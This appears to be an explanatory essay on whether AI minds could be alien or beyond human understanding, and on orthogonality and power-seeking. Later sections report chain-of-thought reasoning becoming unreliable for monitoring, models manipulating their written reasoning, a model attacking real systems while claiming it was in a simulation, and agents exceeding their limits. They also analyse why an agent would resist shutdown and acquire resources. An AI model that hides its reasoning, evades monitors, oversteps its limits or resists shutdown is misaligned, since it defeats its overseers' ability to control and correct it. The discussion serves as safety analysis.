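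Davidson also considers whether a chain of translations could lead to a language that can't be translated into ours. English speakers might translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating. If the Saturnians told them so, the English speakers would have to wonder whether they had translated that remark correctly.

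Davidson rejects two ways of defining an alien scheme without mentioning translation. The first defines it as a different way of organising the world. He argues that a person can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Anyone who says that aliens organise the same things differently has already credited them with many familiar concepts. The second defines an alien scheme as a different way of fitting the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would be one that was largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks people have no grasp of truth independent of translation. English speakers know that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but to say when a foreign sentence is true, they have to translate it.

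### What Davidson's argument establishes

Davidson's conclusion is about what people could judge, so to show that radically alien minds are impossible, he would also need the premise that nothing is a mind unless people could identify it as one. His argument about truth comes close to supporting that premise, because if "true but untranslatable" means nothing, no alien scheme can be imagined. However, he also refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single scheme, because he thinks that if people cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, they cannot intelligibly say that they are the same either.

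Nagel's reversal is a good reason to reject the further premise. In a later book, *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people who all have a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk to each other but would never understand much of modern physics. If one of them used Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no thoughts were beyond their understanding, ordinary adults would know this was wrong. Some other mind may likewise have thoughts that adults could never understand.

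Davidson might answer, correctly, that ordinary adults could still interpret the permanent nine-year-olds. But the nine-year-olds could not fully interpret the adults. Davidson says in passing that he will neglect such asymmetries, yet they matter most to anyone worried about a mind more capable than a human one.

Davidson's argument also allows for a mind that is only partly alien, because he accepts that translation can fail locally as long as it succeeds almost everywhere else. A grandmaster and a beginner watching the same chess game agree on the rules, the position of every piece and whose turn it is, but they may see very different things in the position. An AI might similarly agree with people on millions of ordinary facts and still have a few concepts that people could not learn. This would meet Davidson's requirement of general agreement, yet those few concepts might be the ones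 that explained the AI's most important decisions. Whether present language models have any such concepts is a question for experiment.

Davidson's argument is therefore strong as an account of how people identify minds. If people identify a mind through its language, they will find much in common with it, but this does not assure them that they have found every mind.

### Dennett's intentional stance

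The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of a mind, a test that does not require language. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

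For example, a player facing a chess program cannot calculate its electrical states and may know nothing about its code, but can still expect it to rescue a threatened queen. For Dennett, a system has a mind to the extent that people can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. A thermostat barely qualifies, because the only belief worth attributing to it concerns the temperature, and a simple account of the mechanism predicts everything it does.

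Dennett's test gives a mixed result for Lem's ocean. If we suppose that the ocean wants a stable orbit, we can predict that it will correct the next disturbance, but attributing any other belief or desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. By this test, the ocean's known behaviour shows little more sign of a mind than a thermostat's does.

Whether something appears to have a mind may depend on who is observing it. A colony of organisms might carry out plans lasting 50,000 years. To people who had watched it for a century, it might seem to grow like moss. Observers who lived for a million years could easily predict its behaviour by attributing plans to it. Dennett believes that the patterns an observer finds from the intentional stance are real, whether or not anyone notices them. On that view, the colony has a mind that humans have failed to detect.

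The alternative is to count only humans' predictions, which would make having a mind depend on how long humans live and how much they can remember. Dennett's test therefore rules out unrecognisable minds only if the observers must be human. Otherwise, it allows for them, and it can be used to explain what people have missed when they fail to recognise one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind is permanently beyond human understanding. The podcast *Conversations with Tyler* introduces him as adamant that the universe is comprehensible. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that anyone can.

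Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation, a field to which he made a major contribution, according to Barnum's (2012) review of the book in *Physics Today*. Given enough time and memory, a universal Turing machine can run any program, and Deutsch believes that explanation is universal in a similar way. People guess at explanations and criticise their guesses, and he thinks this process can reach every kind of explanation. If another mind is faster or remembers more, people can compensate with notes, computers or improved brains. He considers the belief that some part of the world is beyond human explanation to be no better than a belief in the supernatural.

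A participant in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that human memory is finite, so the limit on how much people can remember also limits what kinds of things they can understand. The smallest adequate theory of a mind might be too big for any human to hold in memory. Brains may also have built-in structures that nobody can erase and replace the way a programmer replaces software.

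Suppose an explanation of an alien's decision has a trillion steps that a reader must follow in order. At one step per second, without sleep, this would take about 31,700 years. If a thousand people could each check a different part, they would finish in about 32 years, but nobody would have followed the whole explanation.

Deutsch's best reply is that people rarely need every step. They understand why a kettle boils without tracking each molecule, because temperature summarises what trillions of molecules are doing. A mind that achieves its goals in a complicated world must also have some regularity, which makes a shorter explanation possible. But that explanation may still be too long for a person. The shortest good account of a mind might have a billion steps instead of a trillion, and at one step per second it would still take almost 32 years to follow.

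Running a program is also different from understanding it. A clerk could, in principle, carry out an alien's thinking by hand, one instruction at a time, without knowing what any of it was about. Computational universality guarantees only that the clerk can do this. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always find out what the instructions mean, which the theory of computation does not establish.

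Deutsch's "in principle" claim can therefore be defended for people with unlimited time and the ability to extend their own minds, but not for anyone alive today. He is also concerned with explanation, so he could be right about an alien's concepts and behaviour even if Nagel is right that its experience is inaccessible to people.

### Roden's open-ended posthumans

The philosopher David Roden argues that people cannot know in advance what posthuman minds would be like. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defines posthumans by their independence from the "Wide Human", rather than by any particular ability or body. The Wide Human is the network of people and the technologies that depend on them, including toothbrushes and phones. Something becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to leave this network and function independently, and its descendants are posthuman too. AI systems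 could qualify, as could altered humans or synthetic organisms. Even a very clever program has not disconnected if it still needs people to maintain it and supply its power.

This definition leaves a posthuman's nature open. One of Roden's examples is a group whose members think together in a rich format that is not like language. They might have no beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. Davidson's interpreter would then have no sentences to match with circumstances.

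Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* defends this openness, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Some philosophers have claimed that any mind must share certain features of human experience, such as its sense of flowing time. Roden replies that people do not fully understand even their own experience. He calls part of it dark because it affects what people feel and do without helping them describe it. For example, people's experience of time seems continuous, but they cannot examine it in fine enough detail to know whether it is. If introspection cannot settle the structure of human experience, it cannot show what every mind must be like.

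This is a good objection to overconfident claims about all possible minds, but it shows only that one way of finding a limit has failed. Physics, computation or the need to survive might still impose limits.

Roden's *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) describes a more extreme case, a hyperplastic agent that can alter any part of its structure as finely as it likes without losing that ability. Roden assumes that beliefs and desires depend on physical states, but that nobody can infer one from the other. So the agent could not predict which beliefs it would have after changing its structure. Roden concludes that it would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and that people could not interpret it.

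The second conclusion does not follow from the first. A dog presumably has no use for the concept of belief, yet its owner can usefully say that it believes there is food in the cupboard. To support the second conclusion, Roden would need to show that a hyperplastic agent would change too quickly for any such description to stay accurate. He accepts that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and uses the case to suggest that human ideas of agency may be too narrow.

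Roden was more cautious in 2013. He wrote that humans might fail to understand posthumans, but that there were no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. If humans have no fixed essence, as he believes, there is no fixed set of things they can never understand. He also suggested that the technology that produced posthumans might produce beings able to think in both formats.

The harder problem is saying what "mind" still means once all the limits are removed. Roden's minimal agent maintains itself and can use its surroundings to survive, a definition that excludes bricks but includes bacteria. He then questions even self-maintenance, because a hyperplastic agent need not preserve any particular form, and he accepts that the concept of an agent becomes "maximally indeterminate". He asks whether anyone can think of an agent that nobody could recognise as one, and does not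 claim to have a comfortable answer.

The claim that an unrecognisable mind might exist has content only if there is some condition a mind must meet, whether or not people can tell that it does. Otherwise there would be no difference between a brick that was such a mind and a brick that was not. Legg and Hutter's condition, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, would be enough, because a system might have goals and achieve them even if people could not tell what they were.

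### Who could set a standard for an unfamiliar mind?

Suppose a committee has to decide whether Lem's ocean is intelligent. The Legg–Hutter test requires a reward, so the ocean would score badly, whatever its abilities, if it took no interest in any reward the committee could offer. A low score could mean that the ocean was unintelligent or that the committee had misunderstood its goals.

If Davidson is right about identification, people can set standards for any mind they can identify through language, because they will share enough beliefs with it to agree on what counts as a mistake. They should not treat failure to interpret a system as proof that it has no mind, so the committee should report only that it found nothing in the ocean that it could interpret.

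Nagel's argument limits what people can say about experience, but it gives the committee no reason to stop judging intelligence. He thinks one creature can grasp another's experience only if the two are similar enough to share a point of view. A standard that included the quality of a bat's experience would therefore need judges more like bats than humans are.

Deutsch's view gives people the most control in the long run, because it implies that they could eventually judge any mind. But examiners usually have a deadline. If people needed a century to understand a mind that an AI judge could understand this year, they would have to postpone their verdict or rely on the AI judge's account.

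Roden argues that nobody can write the standard in advance because people can evaluate posthumans only once they exist, which gives people an interest in creating them. Creating posthumans is a risky way to get evidence. A strange mind might be friendly, but it might also be hostile or indifferent to people, and people might not be able to undo the experiment. Roden replies that a strict ban on technologies with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, but he also expects the evidence needed for a narrower ban to arrive late.

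Beings who could think in both human and posthuman formats might translate for the committee. The committee could not check their translations directly, just as the English speakers could not directly check the Saturnian's translations of Plutonian in Davidson's example. Dennett's emphasis on prediction suggests an indirect check. The translator could say what the ocean wanted and use this to predict 20 events, each about as likely to happen as not. Someone who was guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The committee could decide beforehand how many predictions had to come true, and could check them without understanding the ocean. A good result would still not prove that the translator had described the ocean's goals correctly, because a purely physical theory of the ocean might have predicted the same events.

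## Are AI systems becoming more or less like human minds?

Learning from human text should push language models towards human concepts and ways of speaking. Training with rewards may push them away again, because it reinforces whatever works, whether or not a person would do it that way. The evidence is mixed on which influence is stronger. Recent models can pass for people in short conversations, but research on what happens inside AI systems suggests that they work in less familiar ways. OpenAI also reports that the reasoning its models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to how they work.

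### Passing for human

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. They released their first results in 2025 and published them with a further experiment in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people online, and randomly assigned each to be a judge or a person for the judges to talk to. Each conversation lasted five minutes. Some models received only an explanation of the test. Others also received a persona, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

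Jones and Bergen later recruited another 205 people and extended the conversations to fifteen minutes. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 with a persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% | – |
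| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

A few lines of instructions giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its result by 37 points without changing the underlying model. The result therefore measures whether the model can imitate a certain kind of person when told how, not how closely it resembles a human mind. Benjamin Bergen similarly concludes that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out what that would take.

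A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that the judges noticed a difference and took it as a sign of being human. GPT-5 scored 59%, which is closer to 50%, so by this measure it was harder to distinguish from a person, although the two experiments used different participants and time limits.

Judges in Turing tests tended to believe they were talking to a person when the other player made small typing errors, lacked some knowledge or answered directly and informally. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player took 30 seconds to answer a sum and gave the wrong answer. These traits have little to do with intelligence, and Benjamin Bergen now thinks the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

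The result may not be limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish. Only 36 people completed that experiment, so if each gave one verdict, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

### Differences that judges miss

People who cannot tell a machine from a person may be overlooking differences that are present in the text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) turned 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's first experiments into a test for automatic judges. Each pair contained one conversation with a person and one with a machine. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates how likely a language model is to produce a given text. It identified the person about 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the human judges.

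The persona accounts for much of the human judges' difficulty. They were right 69% of the time about machines without a persona but only 40% about machines with one, which is worse than guessing. The accuracy of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero did about equally well in both cases, so the persona evidently changed how the machine came across but didn't remove the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects.

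A text can therefore seem human to people without having the statistics of human text. That statistical difference does not show that the machine thinks differently from people. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 identified it every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. The language models in the transcripts are now old, so newer ones may be harder to detect.

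The result also weakens Watt's 1996 proposal to reverse the Turing test by making the machine the judge. Watt thought a machine that could tell people from machines about as well as people can would have a similar intuitive understanding of minds, while one that did better might have a different kind of intelligence that was superior at this task. GPTZero did better by calculating probabilities, which requires no understanding of minds.

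Different methods can produce the same answers, which is a general problem for behavioural tests. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people solve it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories in which a character has a false belief, but it did much worse after another researcher made small changes to the stories. It may have matched patterns from familiar stories without working out what the character believed. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the same doubt applies to any model judged only by its answers.

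### Do different networks represent the world in the same way?

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something, such as a colour, a place or the subject of a sentence. Researchers can compare representations in two networks by giving both the same words or pictures and checking whether the ones that produce similar patterns in one network also do so in the other. They cannot compare the networks unit by unit, because each organises its units differently.

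In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards one shared statistical representation of reality, even when they have different training objectives or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. If the world leads every good learner to the same representation, people might share much of it too.

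Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the hypothesis in 2026. After adjusting the similarity measures for model size, they found much weaker evidence of overall convergence. The adjustment matters because a measure that tends to rise with size would make larger models look more alike even if they were not. The networks still represented the same things as close neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues call this more limited claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

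Suppose two networks process the words "dog", "wolf", "trumpet" and "violin". Both place "dog" closest to "wolf" and "trumpet" closest to "violin", but one places "dog" nearer to "trumpet" than to "violin", and the other does the opposite. The words have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but their overall arrangement differs.

Both hypotheses compare models with other models. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on a distinction that people have no concept for. They also mention a proposal that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If that is correct, evidence that models are converging would also be some evidence that they are like people.

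AI systems can get better at a task without becoming more like people. Fel, Linsley, Serre and colleagues compared the strategies that image-recognition models and people use to recognise objects, and found that more accurate models matched the human strategies less well. Models and people could still agree about which things are similar. Both might classify a wolf as similar to a dog, for example, the person because of the shape of its head and the model because of the texture of its fur. The finding concerns vision models, so it does not show that language models become less human-like as they improve.

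### Learning chess concepts from a machine

People may still be able to learn an unfamiliar method. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In a 2025 study, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who improved as a result.

Four players are too few to give a precise estimate of the benefit, and practice alone might account for some improvement. The study is more useful as a counterexample to the idea that people can never understand a concept that a machine developed without them. But such an experiment can confirm only the concepts that people manage to learn, so it cannot show how many others AlphaZero uses. The conditions were also favourable, because grandmasters are exceptionally well prepared to learn chess concepts, a chess position is small enough to take in at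 a glance, and a computer can check whether a move is good. Someone trying to learn a concept from a model that gives policy advice would have none of these advantages.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

A chain of thought seems an easier way to find out how a model thinks, because anyone can read it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company has relied on chains of thought. OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of the text, so people or programs monitoring the text may find the plan there.

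Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is steadily declining and gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable even when they write out no reasoning.

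A model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to observe, but not necessarily less human. A child writes down every step of a long division, while an accountant may do it mentally, which leaves less to read but doesn't make the accountant's mind any stranger. A model's ability to manipulate its own reasoning is more worrying, because what it writes could then be misleading as well as incomplete.

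The essay contains no measurements, so readers cannot tell how fast the method is losing value. Still, Pachocki is admitting a weakness in his own company's main way of checking its models, which makes the claim more credible. He hopes researchers can slow the decline, for example by training monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its text.

Anthropic has found that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its actions. Pierucci and colleagues describe the company's investigation of several cybersecurity tests in 2026. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach real companies' systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks did not reliably stop, which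 casts doubt on the obvious explanation that the model was mistaken. Anthropic revised its account of the incident and warned against inferring what the model believed from its chain of thought alone.

Pachocki also argues that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". An AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough respects, without matching them in all. As it surpasses people in more respects, it becomes harder to say how capable it is. The uneven results on easy and difficult tasks discussed above support this part of his argument.

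Pachocki adds that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Different processes can still produce similar results, as when octopuses and humans separately evolved similar eyes. But Pachocki concludes only that people cannot assume a machine will follow human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would, which is a reasonable caution. He notes that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them.

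### A human-like character, or something behind it?

People who talk to an AI assistant seem to meet a single character, usually polite and helpful. Researchers disagree about what produces it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, in which a language model first learns from human text to simulate many characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, people can describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly the terms they use for each other, and bad behaviour means that training has selected or produced a bad character.

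The rival account is the Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only acts the part of the Assistant, and its own psychology and goals might be alien. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Marks and colleagues treat this as one end of a range of possibilities. A model might also be mostly character, with a few tendencies that belong to no character.

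The Turing test results do not help to decide between the two accounts, because a model that has learned to simulate many people should be able to play an introverted student, and so should a capable agent that is pretending. The table lists some tests that would have different results under the two accounts.

| Test | Expected result if the character explains the behaviour | Expected result if there is a separate agent |
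|---|---|---|
| Have the model play many characters with conflicting aims | Its aims change with the character | It keeps pursuing some aim that none of the characters would have |
| Weaken the internal patterns that carry the character | Its aims weaken too | It pursues the same aim in a different manner |
| Train it further on very difficult goals | Its character changes in ways people can describe | The character stays the same while the actions serve something else |

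None of these tests would be conclusive. A model might write long answers in every role simply because its training rewarded long answers. To show that a separate agent existed, researchers would need to find an aim that the model kept pursuing by new means after they had blocked the old ones.

Pachocki criticises attempts to make models behave well by selecting a good character. If developers take a model that thinks in a well-intentioned way and train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to distort that thinking to justify whatever achieves the goal. He suspects that this happened in recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model. Pachocki works for a competitor of Anthropic, but his concern is plausible. It does not favour the Shoggoth view, because people also rationalise what they already want to do, and the model may simply have acquired the same fault.

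Evidence from inside models could be more decisive. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described the Jacobian Lens, a method for finding patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call these patterns J-space. Pierucci and colleagues describe J-space as a kind of global workspace, which in psychology means a store of information that many mental processes can use. J-space makes up only a specific part of the model's activity.

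Researchers could alter patterns inside and outside J-space and compare the effects on the model's decisions. If important decisions depended mainly on patterns in J-space, and those patterns matched the reasons the Assistant gave, that would support the persona selection model. If the decisions depended on patterns outside J-space, the Assistant's words would be an incomplete guide to its behaviour. That alone would not reveal a second agent, because a single agent can be unable to explain how it does something, as cyclists are unable to explain how they keep their balance.

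### Concepts for which people have no name

Even full access to J-space would reveal only what a model can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model might also use xeno-representations, distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. If a model had one such concept but otherwise spoke plain English, this would be the kind of local translation failure that Davidson allowed. It would be a much less extreme case than Roden's posthumans without sentence-like beliefs.

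Their most useful idea is to distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can find the same pattern repeatedly, measure its strength and change the model's behaviour by altering it. They have interpreted it when they can also say what it means. For example, researchers have both located and interpreted a pattern that occurs when a model refuses a request. Removing the pattern makes the model refuse much less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more. A xeno-representation would be one that people could locate but not adequately interpret.

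Researchers can extract information from a network that the network never uses, so they must alter a pattern to test whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word or use it for anything. To test whether a network uses a candidate pattern, Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of changing it with the effect of similar random changes, then repeating the test on new data.

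They also argue mathematically that there is room for such concepts. A network's internal state is the list of its activity values at a given moment. A property is any collection of possible states, such as all those in which the refusal pattern is strong. Three possible states give eight properties, counting the empty collection and the one that contains all three. In general, N states give 2^N properties.

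The argument assumes that a network has infinitely many possible states. People can communicate only with finite descriptions, such as sentences, formulas or computer code. All finite descriptions can be put in one numbered list, shortest first. But a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that an infinite set of states has too many properties for any numbered list to contain them all, so some properties have no finite description.

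Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and anyone could in principle describe a property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but argue that most such descriptions would be impossibly long. For example, a hypothetical network of 20 units, each either on or off, has 1,048,576 states and 2^1,048,576 properties. An alphabet of 256 symbols allows only about 2^8,000 texts of up to 1,000 characters, so nearly all of these properties have no description that short.

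The arithmetic is correct, but it counts possible properties rather than the ones a trained model uses. Almost all possible properties are arbitrary collections of states. An untrained network with random connections has just as many, and nobody would say it has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues agree that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question, and their examples are hypothetical.

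The infinite version also does not apply to real networks. Its list of descriptions includes computer code, and a real network is itself a program of finite length, so the program describes every distinction the network computes. Any procedure for locating a representation is likewise a finite description of it, so Cantor's theorem does not place any representation that researchers could locate beyond description. People might still be unable to make sense of a description containing billions of numbers, but that would be a limit of human understanding, which the theorem does not address.

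Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument about why nobody has found a xeno-representation. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truthfulness, and look for it inside the model. Someone who studied a foreign language only by asking for translations of English words would also conclude that it contained nothing unfamiliar. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that none exist. But failing to interpret a pattern would also be weak evidence that it is a xeno-representation, because people might learn the concept later, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

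Pierucci and colleagues suggest that joint training could make xeno-representations more likely, if they exist. AI systems that train together receive rewards for messages that help the group, whether or not people can follow them. In an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that had first learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when the reward depended only on a task that did not involve language. The agents could still communicate with each other. An unreadable code can express ordinary concepts, so the drift does not show that the agents had developed new ones. Adding constraints on grammar and meaning to the training could limit the drift.

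## Could a capable AI pursue goals indifferent to humans?

People who worry that a capable AI could pursue goals that give no weight to human welfare usually rely on two claims. The first is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and the second is that agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power. Critics tend to accept more of the first claim than of the second.

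### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goal, meaning what it wants as an end in itself. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph, where more or less every point describes a possible agent. A superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every cognitive task, could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

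The simplest support for the thesis comes from route planners, which can plan a journey to a casino as well as one to a hospital. Bostrom generalises this to any search for a good plan. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

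The route planner shows that a goal and a level of skill can vary independently in a system that stores them separately. In language models, by contrast, training shapes abilities and tendencies together. The thesis also doesn't establish how often a given combination will occur. A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but this is very unlikely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an online essay, criticizes writers for moving from the claim that hostile AI is possible to the claim that it is likely.

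Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. This is less obvious for language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. But a model can learn what people value without adopting those values as its own goals, so it remains an open question whether his claim holds for language models.

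### How indifference could harm people

An AI could harm people without hating them. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers and electricity would let it calculate more digits. If its computers and a hospital needed the same power station, an AI that gave no weight to the patients would have no reason to leave the hospital any power. Bostrom adds that people might also be an obstacle, since they could switch the AI off or change its goal.

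The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims file tax returns to avoid trouble, though few feel an urge to do it. The table gives his five main examples of such means, with an exception he allows for each.

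| Means | Why it helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can do more for its goal if it is still there | The agent can make copies of itself, so no single copy matters much |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would not work on the present ones | Changing a goal would persuade others to trust the agent |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent can rely on expert advice |
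| Improving technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it is worth |
| Acquiring resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals of similar power have already taken what there is |

Even a modest goal might lead an AI to use resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. An agent that needed to be only 99% sure, or that put even a small value on leaving resources to others, would soon stop.

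### A worked example

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave part of this argument a mathematical form. A simple version has four possible end states, A, B, C and D. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody shuts it down, which is state A. If it goes right, it keeps running and can choose B, C or D later. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, and only that state matters to it.

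If each end state is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, going left is best for a quarter of its possible goals and going right is best for three quarters. The agent usually has to keep running to reach the state it wants, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Turner and colleagues count goals by rearranging rewards. Suppose going left leads only to state A, going right can lead to B, C or D, and the four states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. A is worth the most in six of the 24 possible orders, so going right is best in the other 18. In their proof, they take any order in which A is worth the most and swap A's points with B's, which makes going right best. Swapping A's points with C's or D's has the same effect, so in this example each goal that favours left has three counterparts that favour right.

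They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over the possible goals

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward it gets there. V*(s) is the highest total reward it could collect from that point on, including R(s). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change where it is, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

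Suppose the reward in each end state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in state A has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. Going right increases the agent's power because it can then choose the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4. (This equals the share of goals in the example only by coincidence.)

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues kept the game's rules but varied the reward, and showed that most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

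Their theorems cover agents that always choose the best possible policy in an environment with a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. But the three-quarters figure depends on treating all four favourites as equally likely. If training made shutdown the agent's favourite state nine times in ten, going right would be best only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some arrangements are more likely than others. They also say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, which going right in the example does not do.

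### What would an agent with random desires do?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants Bostrom two debatable assumptions: that a superintelligence will have desires, and that without careful design those desires will be like a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks what an ideally rational agent called Sia would do. If she has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds three biases in what she would choose.

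Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act whose outcome is certain might be very good or very bad by her standards, while the value of an uncertain act is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is less often her best option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities that she chooses each one are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

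She is also biased towards keeping her options open. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait for a choice among four others. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait four times out of five.

The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will face a choice between prizes a and b, and can first alter her desires so that she is certain to choose a. She might care about the alteration itself, so she has three outcomes to compare: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her old desires two times out of three.

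Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. A preference for more choices can conflict with survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play if her desires are random. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

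This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on random desires, but real developers do not draw desires at random. Many of Sia's possible desires are odd, such as wanting to press a particular button for its own sake. A company that trains an agent to finish long projects will probably get one that cares about results that take time, computers and money. Such an agent could have more reason than Sia to acquire resources, but as Gallow points out, it could also be more likely to want what its developers intended. Assuming random desires may therefore understate the danger in one way and overstate it in another.

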